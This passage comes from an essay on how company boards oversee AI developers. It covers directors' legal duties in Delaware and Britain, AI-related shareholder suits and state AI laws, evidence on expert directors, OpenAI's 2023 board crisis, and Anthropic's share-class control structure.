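- they were at fault for a careless choice of expert;
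- the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.

The board that approved $6 billion of chips in the earlier example would easily pass the legal test. It relied on the head of research, who was clearly qualified to discuss training methods. The minutes would record a committee review and a truthful answer to a director's question. They would not mention that the experiments were small, because the directors never learned this.

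### Does the law reward paperwork?

A fair objection is that these rules reward a documented process more than an understanding of the decision. Advice to boards fits this objection. The D&O Diary tells them to "fully document" how they oversee AI, and Newell, who works for an insurance broker, calls process and documentation "the board's best friend", though Newell also wants the discussions to be genuine. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the company records that shareholders can usually demand, mostly to formal ones such as minutes and board papers, which makes the content of the minutes even more important.

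The bad-faith standard can also favour directors who understand less. Suppose a memo reports, in technical language, that a model failed a test the law required it to pass before release. A director who understands the memo and does nothing has knowingly ignored a violation, while one who doesn't understand it may have a defence. Deliberately avoiding bad news can itself be bad faith, but the law gives directors little reason to learn enough to recognise bad news when they receive it.

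Allen answered part of the objection in *Caremark*. He wrote that directors aren't liable even for a decision that a judge considers "stupid", so long as they used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company. A judge who assessed the merits of a technical bet years later would have to choose between disagreeing experts. The judge would be no better at this than the board, and would have the added disadvantage of knowing how the bet turned out.

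The other part of the answer is incentives. Imagine a bet with a 60% chance of making $10 billion and a 40% chance of losing $10 billion. On average it gains $2 billion, so shareholders with varied investments would want the company to take it. A director who owns 0.001% of the company gains $20,000 on average. But suppose that if the bet fails, there is a 5% chance that a court will order the director to pay $20 million. The expected cost to the director is $400,000 (0.4 × 0.05 × $20 million), or 20 times the expected gain, so a sensible director would vote no.

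That is a convincing argument against holding directors liable for bad bets, but a less convincing one for ignoring what they understood. A court could ask whether a board had identified the main assumption behind a bet, without judging whether the assumption was reasonable. Lawyers would probably respond by adding a page of assumptions to every board paper, but in the chip example, the directors might have learned from that page how small the experiments were.

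### Lawsuits over AI

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The closest case was a suit against the leaders of T-Mobile US over an alleged plan by its parent company to pool customer data and train AI on it. A Delaware judge dismissed that suit because the shareholder had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue (Law360, 2024).

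Suits filed since late 2025 have mostly gone to other courts, and none appears to have produced a ruling on whether directors failed in their duties. One of the earlier suits concerned DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising. The D&O Diary (2025) describes it as part of a shift from accusing companies of exaggerating their AI prospects to accusing them of hiding AI risks.

Most of the 2026 suits are about copyright. In April a shareholder sued Adobe's leaders in federal court in California, alleging that they knowingly let the company train small language models on pirated books (The D&O Diary, 2026). A similar suit followed in June. On June 30 a shareholder sued Microsoft's leaders in Washington State, partly for investing in OpenAI and supplying the computing power for its training (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors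 & officers*, 2026). Another suit, in Illinois, concerns Nvidia's AI training (Hockley, *Nvidia faces shareholder suit over AI training and ‘fraudulent scheme’*, 2026), and one in California concerns Apple (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

These shareholders argue that the boards knowingly chose an illegal AI strategy, which is a stronger legal claim than arguing that they chose a bad one. The Microsoft complaint alleges that directors "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI, as quoted by The D&O Diary (2026). Regular reports make it harder to claim that a board had no oversight system, but they can help show what it knew.

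But courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is illegal, so a director who approves something that might be lawful has not clearly chosen to break the law. The law professor Ann Lipton, quoted in ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI*, thinks the early suits may be "feelers" to see how courts respond. Newell says that, apart from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, most of the huge liabilities predicted in these suits haven't materialised.

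Even a ruling might reveal little about Delaware's approach to AI. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California, so Delaware precedents would guide those courts but not bind them. A challenge in Delaware to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI may come closer to testing how a board made a large financial bet. CLS Blue Sky Blog listed that challenge among its news links in November 2026.

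### Rules written for AI developers

AI-specific rules vary in how far they address boards, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to define who is responsible for the most serious risks at every level of the company, including who oversees the people managing those risks. They can meet this commitment by, among other steps, assigning that oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body, such as a separate council. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

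California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly regulates the company rather than its directors. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require a board committee or a vote by directors before a model is released.

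SB 53 does give directors one source of technical warnings that the chief executive can't legally shut off. Large developers must let employees who work on safety risks report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. They must share these reports, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. This wouldn't have helped with the chips, because wasting $6 billion doesn't endanger the public.

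New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for complying with their safety protocols. Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. The final law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, but it does not assign any task specifically to the board and seems to have no counterpart to California's quarterly reports to directors.

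The American laws may affect boards more through Delaware law than through their own text. Akin warned in March 2026 that AI regulation was too patchy to give directors a reliable baseline. SB 53 gives directors of the largest developers at least part of one. If a company's framework promises to test every new model for a dangerous ability, skipping the test can now break California law. Directors who learned of this and did nothing would look more like a board that ignored a violation than like SolarWinds' board. No court has yet applied the duty of oversight this way. Proving what directors knew could also be hard, since Bongiorno and colleagues note that opaque AI systems are harder to monitor internally.

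### How Britain differs

British law sets a higher standard for directors' understanding than Delaware law does. Under the Companies Act 2006, directors must show the care, skill and diligence expected of a reasonable person in their role, and a director with special expertise must also meet the standard expected of someone with that expertise. An AI researcher on a British board therefore can't defend a careless decision by saying that the other directors knew no better. Unlike Delaware companies, British companies also can't excuse directors in advance from liability for negligence.

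Courts have applied the standard to a technical business before. The bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson lost more than £800 million on bets that his superiors in London had failed to supervise. The High Court barred three former directors from running companies and said that directors have a continuing duty to know and understand enough of the business to do their jobs. Directors may delegate work, the court said, but they must still supervise it.

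In practice, British directors seldom face such a test. Shareholders need a court's permission to continue a derivative claim, and many cases against directors come only after a company has failed. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes even the basic duty to act in a company's best interests as "rarely enforced". A British board that approved the $6 billion chip purchase would face stricter written law than a Delaware board, but its risk from lawsuits would probably not be much greater unless the company went bankrupt.

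## Whether expert directors make a difference

Since the law rarely holds directors liable for failing to understand a business risk, the argument for recruiting experts depends on what they achieve. Companies with AI-savvy boards are more profitable than others in their industries, but nobody has shown that the directors are the reason. Better studies from other fields suggest that directors who know an industry make a company more valuable. The evidence on risk is less reassuring, because large banks with more financial experts on their boards did worse in the 2008 crisis.

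### The MIT studies

Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards*, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, describes a study of 2,788 listed American companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Woerner and three colleagues used machine learning to search the biographies of 28,779 directors for 162 words built from 31 basic terms. These included "AI", but also "privacy technology" and "technology ethics". A board counted as "digitally and AI savvy" if at least three of its directors qualified.

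In 2024, 26% of boards met this standard. Their companies' return on equity (profit as a percentage of the shareholders' stake in the business) averaged 10.9 percentage points above the industry average. The other 74% of companies were 3.8 points below it. Companies with savvy boards also had stock market values $15.5 billion above their industry average, while the others were $5.4 billion below.

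The study found a single gap in profitability, of 14.7 points, between companies with savvy boards and the rest. It did not separately find that savvy boards help and that other boards hurt. If the industry averages come from the same companies, the amounts above and below them have to cancel out, and 0.26 × 10.9 and 0.74 × 3.8 do both come to 2.8. A reader could therefore calculate the 3.8 from the 26% and the 10.9 alone. The market values balance in the same way, at about $4 billion on each side.

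An earlier study by the same centre found a similar pattern in 2019. The researchers analysed the biographies of 40,000 directors and rated 24% of large companies' boards as digitally savvy, according to *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Banner's *Assessing the Impact of a Digitally Savvy Board on Company Performance* says the term then covered social media, mobile technology, data analytics, cloud computing and internet-connected devices. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that companies with savvy boards had 38% higher revenue growth and 17% higher profit margins. Companies with only one or two savvy directors did not do better. One board chair told the researchers that two such directors "talked mostly to each other", but that with three, digital technology became part of every board conversation.

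When the researchers repeated the 2019 analysis in 2024 with the old keywords, 72% of boards qualified and the link with financial performance had disappeared. It returned only with the new list. Woerner attributes this to ordinary digital knowledge becoming common and no longer giving a company an advantage. That is plausible, but successful technology companies are usually the first to put the newest technology in their directors' biographies. An updated keyword list would then keep identifying successful companies even if their directors contributed nothing.

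### Success may attract experts

The 2024 results don't show that AI-savvy boards cause better performance, despite the stronger claim in the title of Weill, Woerner and Banner's article, *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*. A company that already makes a lot of money from technology has more reason to appoint technical directors, and technical people have more reason to join it.

A hypothetical industry of 100 companies shows how large a gap this could produce. Thirty of the companies have excellent technology and a return on equity of 30%. The other 70 have a return of 10%, so the industry average is 16%. Directors have no effect on profits, but 22 of the 26 companies with savvy boards are among the successful 30. The companies with savvy boards would then have an average return of 26.9%, which is 10.9 points above the industry average, and the others would average 12.2%, which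 is 3.8 points below it, the same differences as in the MIT study.

Board size could also contribute. If 15% of directors qualified as savvy and were spread randomly across boards, a board of 12 would have a 26% chance of including at least three, compared with 11% for a board of eight. Larger companies tend to have larger boards, so companies that are already large are more likely to meet a fixed threshold of three. Woerner notes that the companies with savvy boards were probably larger.

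The MIT study's keywords must also be fairly broad. By EY's narrower count, fewer than 2% of boards would have three AI experts if those experts were spread across boards at random. Many of the directors the study classed as savvy are probably executives who have worked with technology, and few of them could judge an AI developer's training plan.

A more convincing study would follow companies over time and check whether their results improved more after a third expert joined the board than results at similar companies that had not appointed one. Even then, a company might have recruited the expert because it was about to launch a promising product, which could itself explain the improvement.

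### Is the expert in a position to help?

MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, looked at whether boards use their AI experts. In *Enhancing AI Governance*, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood studied 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. The share with at least one AI expert on the board rose from 15% in December 2021 to 25% in June 2025. They had an AI model, GPT-5, read the directors' biographies, and they used each director's latest biography for the whole period. The increase therefore came from changes in board membership, not from reworded biographies, which may have inflated other counts.

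Only 14% of boards had what Tufford and colleagues call "integrated" expertise. To count, a board needed at least one AI expert who also:

- was independent of management and of any controlling shareholder;
- owned at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or served at a company with a share ownership policy for directors;
- sat on no more than three boards in total;
- led the board in some way, or belonged to a committee responsible for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk.

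Slightly more than half of the boards with an AI expert passed, so the figures from Tufford and colleagues don't support their conclusion that most boards with AI expertise have failed to integrate it. The 14% pass rate is a share of all boards, including the three-quarters that had no expert.

The tests are also only a rough guide to influence. An expert who sits on the pay committee passes the last one, but an expert who chairs the technology committee and has no other role fails, even though that committee may do most of the board's work on AI. Investors who were shown the results by MSCI pointed out that European directors can fail the share ownership test because European companies seldom pay directors in shares. Some of these investors thought a minimum level of AI knowledge across the whole board might matter more than one well-placed specialist.

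The framework reasonably assumes that an expert without time, independence or a formal role will achieve little. Tufford and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasija and others that found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director had expertise, independence, motivation and time. The MSCI study can show how many boards have given an AI expert a suitable position, but it did not compare companies' results or mistakes, so it cannot show whether those boards make better decisions.

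### Directors who know the industry

Economists have studied a similar question with better methods. They asked whether companies benefit from outside directors who have worked in their industry. The main difficulty, as with the studies of friendly and strict boards, is that companies choose their own directors. Von Meyerinck, Oesch and Schmid (2016), in *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?*, dealt with this by looking at share prices immediately after news about a director.

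They examined 688 appointments to S&P 500 boards between 2005 and 2010. Stock returns around the announcement were about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher when the new director had experience in the industry. For a company worth $20 billion, that is $80 million to $140 million. They then looked at the deaths of 200 directors, because a company doesn't choose when a director dies. Share prices reacted worse when the director who died had industry experience.

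This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of profits, though von Meyerinck and colleagues could not completely rule out that better-suited companies and directors had found each other. Share prices also measure what investors expected the directors to contribute, and investors may just have liked an impressive biography.

*Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?* (Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues, 2012) studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 2000 to 2008. Companies with more independent directors from the same industry corrected their published earnings less often, tied the chief executive's pay and job more closely to performance, and produced more patents, which later patents cited more often. They also performed better overall, but only if they spent money on research and development. Having more independent directors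 without industry experience was not linked to fewer earnings corrections or better overall performance.

That last result seems encouraging for AI developers, but *Industry expert directors* (Drobetz, von Meyerinck and colleagues, 2018) found that directors' industry experience is associated with a smaller increase in company value in fast-changing industries, which it defined by rapid sales growth, heavy research spending, frequent mergers, strong competitive threats and changing products. AI has all of these features. The two results can both be true, since a company that does some research may need expert directors more than one that does none, even though their knowledge goes out of date sooner in a fast-changing field. The paper also found a stronger link between industry experience and company value at companies with large investment programmes, which AI developers have.

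Expert directors may also favour their own field. CFO magazine describes research by Jesse Ellis, Edward Fee and Shawn Thomas on companies that operate in several industries. When a director had experience in one of those industries, the company invested more in that part of its business, and on average this reduced its profits and value. The finding hardly applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which do little besides AI. It is more relevant to Alphabet, or to a bank or retailer that appoints a former AI executive to its board.

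All these studies define expertise by where someone has worked. A former sales director of a software company could count as an industry expert at an AI developer without being able to understand a research memo. The studies therefore show the value of knowing a business and its competitors, but they are only weak evidence for the value of technical knowledge.

### Banks before the 2008 crisis

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. Yet after the crisis, many critics blamed bank boards for having too few people who understood finance.

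A 2010 draft of the paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, covers between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008. Directors counted as experts if they had worked in a financial institution, held a finance job at another company, taught a subject such as finance or economics, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the institutions had no such experts.

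Shares in these institutions fell by an average of 40% in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of experts on their boards was associated with a further drop of about 5%. Once Minton and colleagues accounted for factors such as how much each bank had lent against property, this link disappeared for the full sample but remained among the larger half of the banks. Large banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They had not lent more against property than other banks, so the experts seem to have influenced how the banks financed themselves more than what they lent for.

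In a 2011 summary, Minton and colleagues suggested two explanations. Experts may have been too comfortable with complicated financial products. Or they may have understood that shareholders can profit from risks that are bad for everyone else.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes its depositors $92 billion, which leaves shareholders with $8 billion. It can take a gamble with an equal chance of making $10 billion or losing $12 billion, for an average loss of $1 billion. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders have $18 billion. If it fails, they have nothing and owe nothing more, and the depositors, or the government that insures them, absorb the remaining $4 billion of the loss. The shareholders therefore end up with $9 billion on average, $1 billion more than they started with. An expert who represented only the shareholders would vote for the gamble, while a director who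 didn't follow the calculation might vote against it out of caution.

The study doesn't prove that experts caused the losses. Banks that wanted to take risks may have recruited directors from finance, although Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans. They also acknowledge that Fernandes and Fich, who measured expertise by directors' average years in banking, got very different results. The findings may therefore depend heavily on how expertise is defined.

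In *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016), John Almandoz and András Tilcsik described their study of 1,307 small American banks between 1996 and 2012. They found that, overall, the proportion of bankers on a board made no clear difference to whether a bank survived. But among banks that were growing quickly, making unusual kinds of loans or facing intense local competition, those with many bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

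Their 73 interviews with bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants suggest why. Experienced bankers relied on old habits and were confident they could make almost any deal work. IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) adds that pressure to live up to their reputations may have led experts to hide gaps in their knowledge. Directors from other professions asked for fuller explanations but were less willing to challenge colleagues with decades in banking.

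AI developers also grow quickly, sell unfamiliar products and face intense competition. But their boards have a different problem from the one Almandoz and Tilcsik describe, because most boards have no AI expert or only one. Most of the banks they studied had at least two bankers on a board of about ten. They recommend balancing experts with other directors, not avoiding experts. A developer that recruited three or four AI researchers would have reason to keep several directors from other fields.

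### Better strategy or less risk?

The knowledge that helps a board choose successful projects is different from the knowledge that helps it refuse or reduce a risk. One person can have both, but a company that recruits a director for one kind may not get the other. A researcher who has spent ten years making models larger would be well placed to question a $6 billion plan based on experiments at 1% of the intended scale. A specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities might have no opinion on the training method but would know how easily a test can miss one.

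Whether expert directors reduce risk seems to depend as much on who bears the losses as on what the directors know. False accounts and wasteful investments hurt shareholders, and Masulis and colleagues found fewer earnings corrections at companies whose directors knew the industry. Bank shareholders can gain from some dangerous risks, and banks with more expertise on their boards took more risk. If the same holds for AI, expert directors will help more with a compute contract that could ruin the company than with the release of a model that could help criminals attack a hospital. An expert who knew that the company would lose little from such an attack might even be more willing to approve the release.

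A board that wants an expert to restrain risk should therefore recruit someone who has studied how the technology fails, and make clear that the job includes considering harm to people outside the company. When Boeing settled the lawsuit over the 737 MAX crashes, it promised to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety (Nili and Shapira, 2023, *Expert Directors*). Even this promise is fairly broad, since a career airline executive who had never investigated an accident could arguably qualify.

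Formal limits may restrain banks better than expertise does. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies, found that those whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which set out how much risk a bank is willing to take, performed significantly better. The banks adopted these practices after regulators intervened, so the result is weak evidence of what boards would do voluntarily. But a limit that the board sets in advance can at least constrain an expert who later becomes enthusiastic about a deal.

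### The case against a designated expert

In April 2026, *Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, advised companies to think carefully before appointing a director as their AI expert. It says that very few companies depend on AI enough to need one. It also warns that candidates are scarce, that other directors may defer to the expert and learn less themselves, and that experts often have conflicts of interest. It adds that these concerns should not stop a company that finds a good candidate.

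Most companies that only use AI can reasonably follow this advice, but it is much less convincing for AI developers. AI is one concern among many at a restaurant chain, whereas it is the business itself at Anthropic or OpenAI, so knowledge of AI there is closer to the industry experience that von Meyerinck and colleagues studied.

The pool of candidates is small, but boards haven't exhausted it. Tufford and colleagues identified only 286 AI experts among 14,528 directors, or 2%. Most sat on just one corporate board, and holding too many seats was the least common reason for failing MSCI's tests. Companies can find specialists quickly when they want them, as they did in cybersecurity. According to Nili and Shapira, S&P 500 companies added 199 directors described as cybersecurity experts between 2019 and 2022. Some of those descriptions were probably generous. A member of one nominating committee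 told Nili and Shapira that under outside pressure "everybody's checking every box".

Companies may also appoint specialists who can't contribute to the rest of the board's work. A committee chair told Nili and Shapira that a cybersecurity expert who had never helped run a company might be of limited use. They point to Chipotle, which credited a new director with four skills, including cybersecurity, while its average director had more than seven. They also cite research showing that boards with a wider range of skills don't perform better, perhaps because directors with little in common find it harder to communicate.

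These are good reasons to choose a specialist carefully, but they are weaker reasons for an AI developer to avoid one than for Chipotle. A developer's board already has people who understand accounts, contracts and pay, and a researcher with little business experience could learn from them.

The most serious objection is that other directors will defer to the expert. Almandoz and Tilcsik's interviews support it, and directors who know little about AI have even less basis for challenging an expert than a lawyer has for challenging a banker. But directors on a board without an expert also defer to someone, usually the head of research or the chief executive, who wants the plan approved. Deferring to a fellow director is less dangerous, provided that director really is independent.

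Nobody seems to have measured whether appointing an AI expert makes other directors learn less. Nili and Shapira allow that it could do the opposite, because directors may prepare more thoroughly when they expect to have to persuade colleagues who think differently. The number of experts may also matter. In the MIT interviews, the chair quoted earlier saw the whole board join the conversation only after a third expert arrived. Boards can also reduce deference to the expert by asking them to explain the main assumption behind a plan in plain language, and by hearing from other directors before the expert gives an opinion.

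Gesser and colleagues also argue that boards can get expertise from managers and outside advisers, whom Delaware law lets them rely on in good faith. Many boards already do this. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, companies were more likely to improve their boards' knowledge of AI through management briefings and director education than through recruitment. But management briefings leave directors dependent on the people they are supposed to oversee.

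Outside advisers avoid that problem if the board chooses them, but somebody first has to notice that the board needs advice. Nili and Shapira argue that overconfident executives are unlikely to invite an outsider who might tell them they are wrong, whereas they can't avoid an expert who sits on the board. One of their interviewees also pointed out, "Once the outside advisors' engagement is done, they're done." A director would still be there a year later, when the company had the results of its next experiment and the board had to decide whether to keep paying for the chips.

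## Who can overrule the chief executive

An expert director who thinks a plan is wrong needs enough votes to stop it, and the board must then keep to its decision under pressure from the chief executive's supporters. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within five days. Nvidia's board ruled out the return of its former chief executive in November 2026, then reinstated him within a week. Both boards had the legal right to keep to their decisions. Meta's board has that right formally but not in practice, because its chief executive controls the election of every director. A trust, the founders and the staff share control of Anthropic, and nobody has yet tested this arrangement.

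### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors chose their own successors, and no shareholder could remove them. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. McCauley had joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

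Toner and McCauley have described several things that Altman did not tell them. The best known is the release of ChatGPT, which Toner learned of from Twitter. She said at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 that this hadn't surprised her, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). Toner has also said Altman didn't tell the board that he legally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. OpenAI has said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

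Another complaint was that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety panel it shared with OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. It also reports McCauley's testimony that Altman was not open enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. In the autumn of 2023 Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and Altman allegedly misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

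Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He approached the outside directors and sent them a 52-page memo, much of it based on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati's testimony that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any one incident.

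The crisis itself took less than a week:

- On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, heard only minutes before the public did. The announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. Brockman resigned, and Murati became interim chief executive.
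- Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. Altman asked Murati by text whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Late on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
- On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said that he regretted his part in the dismissal.
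- Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

The letter overstated how much the staff agreed, and the directors could not see the doubts behind some of the signatures. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Murati was discussing Altman's return with him while privately supporting the decision to remove him, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

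### Altman's side and the outside review

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He had earlier said he should have handled his dispute with one director with more grace. Taylor and Summers, after several months on the new board, wrote that they had found him forthcoming on all relevant issues. The ChatGPT launch can also be fairly defended, because OpenAI released it as a "research preview" of technology that developers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to become so popular.

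The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the firm blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Altman then rejoined the board.

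These findings support both sides. A board that loses trust in its chief executive has a legitimate reason to act, even if no product was unsafe. But OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the directors' examples. The new board also had an interest in a result that let the company move on.

The trial testimony also calls for caution. Musk owns a competitor, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers used the former directors' and executives' statements to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk himself had once sought a controlling stake in OpenAI and wanted that control to pass to his children. Still, Toner and McCauley had publicly made much the same complaints two years before the trial, and Murati and Sutskever, who had never been Musk's allies in the case, supported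 those complaints under oath.

### What OpenAI's board lacked

The directors lacked information for most of 2023, but by November the memo, Murati's account and their own experience gave them enough to decide. But much of this evidence was second-hand. Sutskever later acknowledged that he had not checked some of the stories in his memo with the people involved, and he described the board's process as rushed.

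The main problem for OpenAI's board was deciding whether to believe what Altman told them, and technical knowledge couldn't settle that. Few boards have had more expertise. Sutskever was one of the most accomplished AI researchers in the world, Brockman had built much of OpenAI's engineering team, and Toner had studied AI policy for years.

The lack of a public explanation did more damage. The day after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Employees had to guess why Altman had been dismissed, and many wrongly guessed that the directors wanted to slow the company down. The directors had reasons to say little, because giving examples could have exposed Murati and Sutskever and invited a lawsuit. But a few specific, checked examples on the day of the dismissal would have given undecided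 employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

Even a good explanation might have failed, because the directors had legal power but little practical power. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Its employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale could have collapsed without Altman. According to the employees' letter, when staff warned that the company might not survive, the directors replied that its destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That may have been a correct reading of a non-profit's duties, but it gave employees who expected to profit from the share sale no reason to stay.

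The directors still won some concessions in return for giving way. Brockman lost his board seat, Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, one of the four directors who had voted against the two men remained, and an outside firm investigated. The board could probably have held out for more if it had had a successor the staff trusted and a second source of computing power.

### Public benefit corporations

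OpenAI's business and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it materially affects. Anthropic defines its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may also spend money on safety, but they must be able to connect that spending to shareholders' long-term interests.

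ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the difference between a conventional corporation and a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's very high offer just because they thought he would run the site unfairly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

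But the form allows such decisions more than it requires them. Delaware courts accept a balance that informed and disinterested directors have struck, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public can't sue over the balance. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, and most large shareholders are unlikely to complain that a company earned too much. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Existing listed examples, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker, offer little guidance because they are far smaller and sell far less dangerous products.

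Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion than usual, so they matter even more. At OpenAI, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business, Stokel-Walker reports. In that respect it is as powerful as the board was in 2023. But it also owns 26% of the business, and many of its directors also sit on the business's board. If a dismissal caused staff to leave, the foundation's wealth would shrink. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

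### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic, which listed its shares on November 19, 2026, tried to solve the same problem by splitting control among several groups. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its five classes of shares in detail.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes together |
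| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, through a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, through a single share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders' share lets them decide who fills the three board seats outside the trust's control, along with almost everything else that shareholders vote on. It has no economic value, and selling new shares can't dilute it. The founders would keep this power even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public investors, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of at least three of the other six founders to use the share.

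Dismissing Amodei would take a majority of the board. If all seven seats were full and the three directors outside the trust's control supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October, one of the trust's seats was empty, so the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. With the same split, a vote to dismiss him would have tied at three to three and failed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that under the company's charter before the listing, the chief executive could also break ties.

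Employees also have a say over one of the trust's four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, the board's nominating committee can object when the trust picks a director for that seat or removes one without alleging misconduct, and employees then vote on the decision. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies controlled by one shareholder or group.

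This explains Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' three seats plus the contested seat make a majority. Suppose the director in the contested seat sided with the founders over a $40 billion contract. The trust could try to replace the director, but if a staff vote kept the director in place, the contract would pass by four votes to three.

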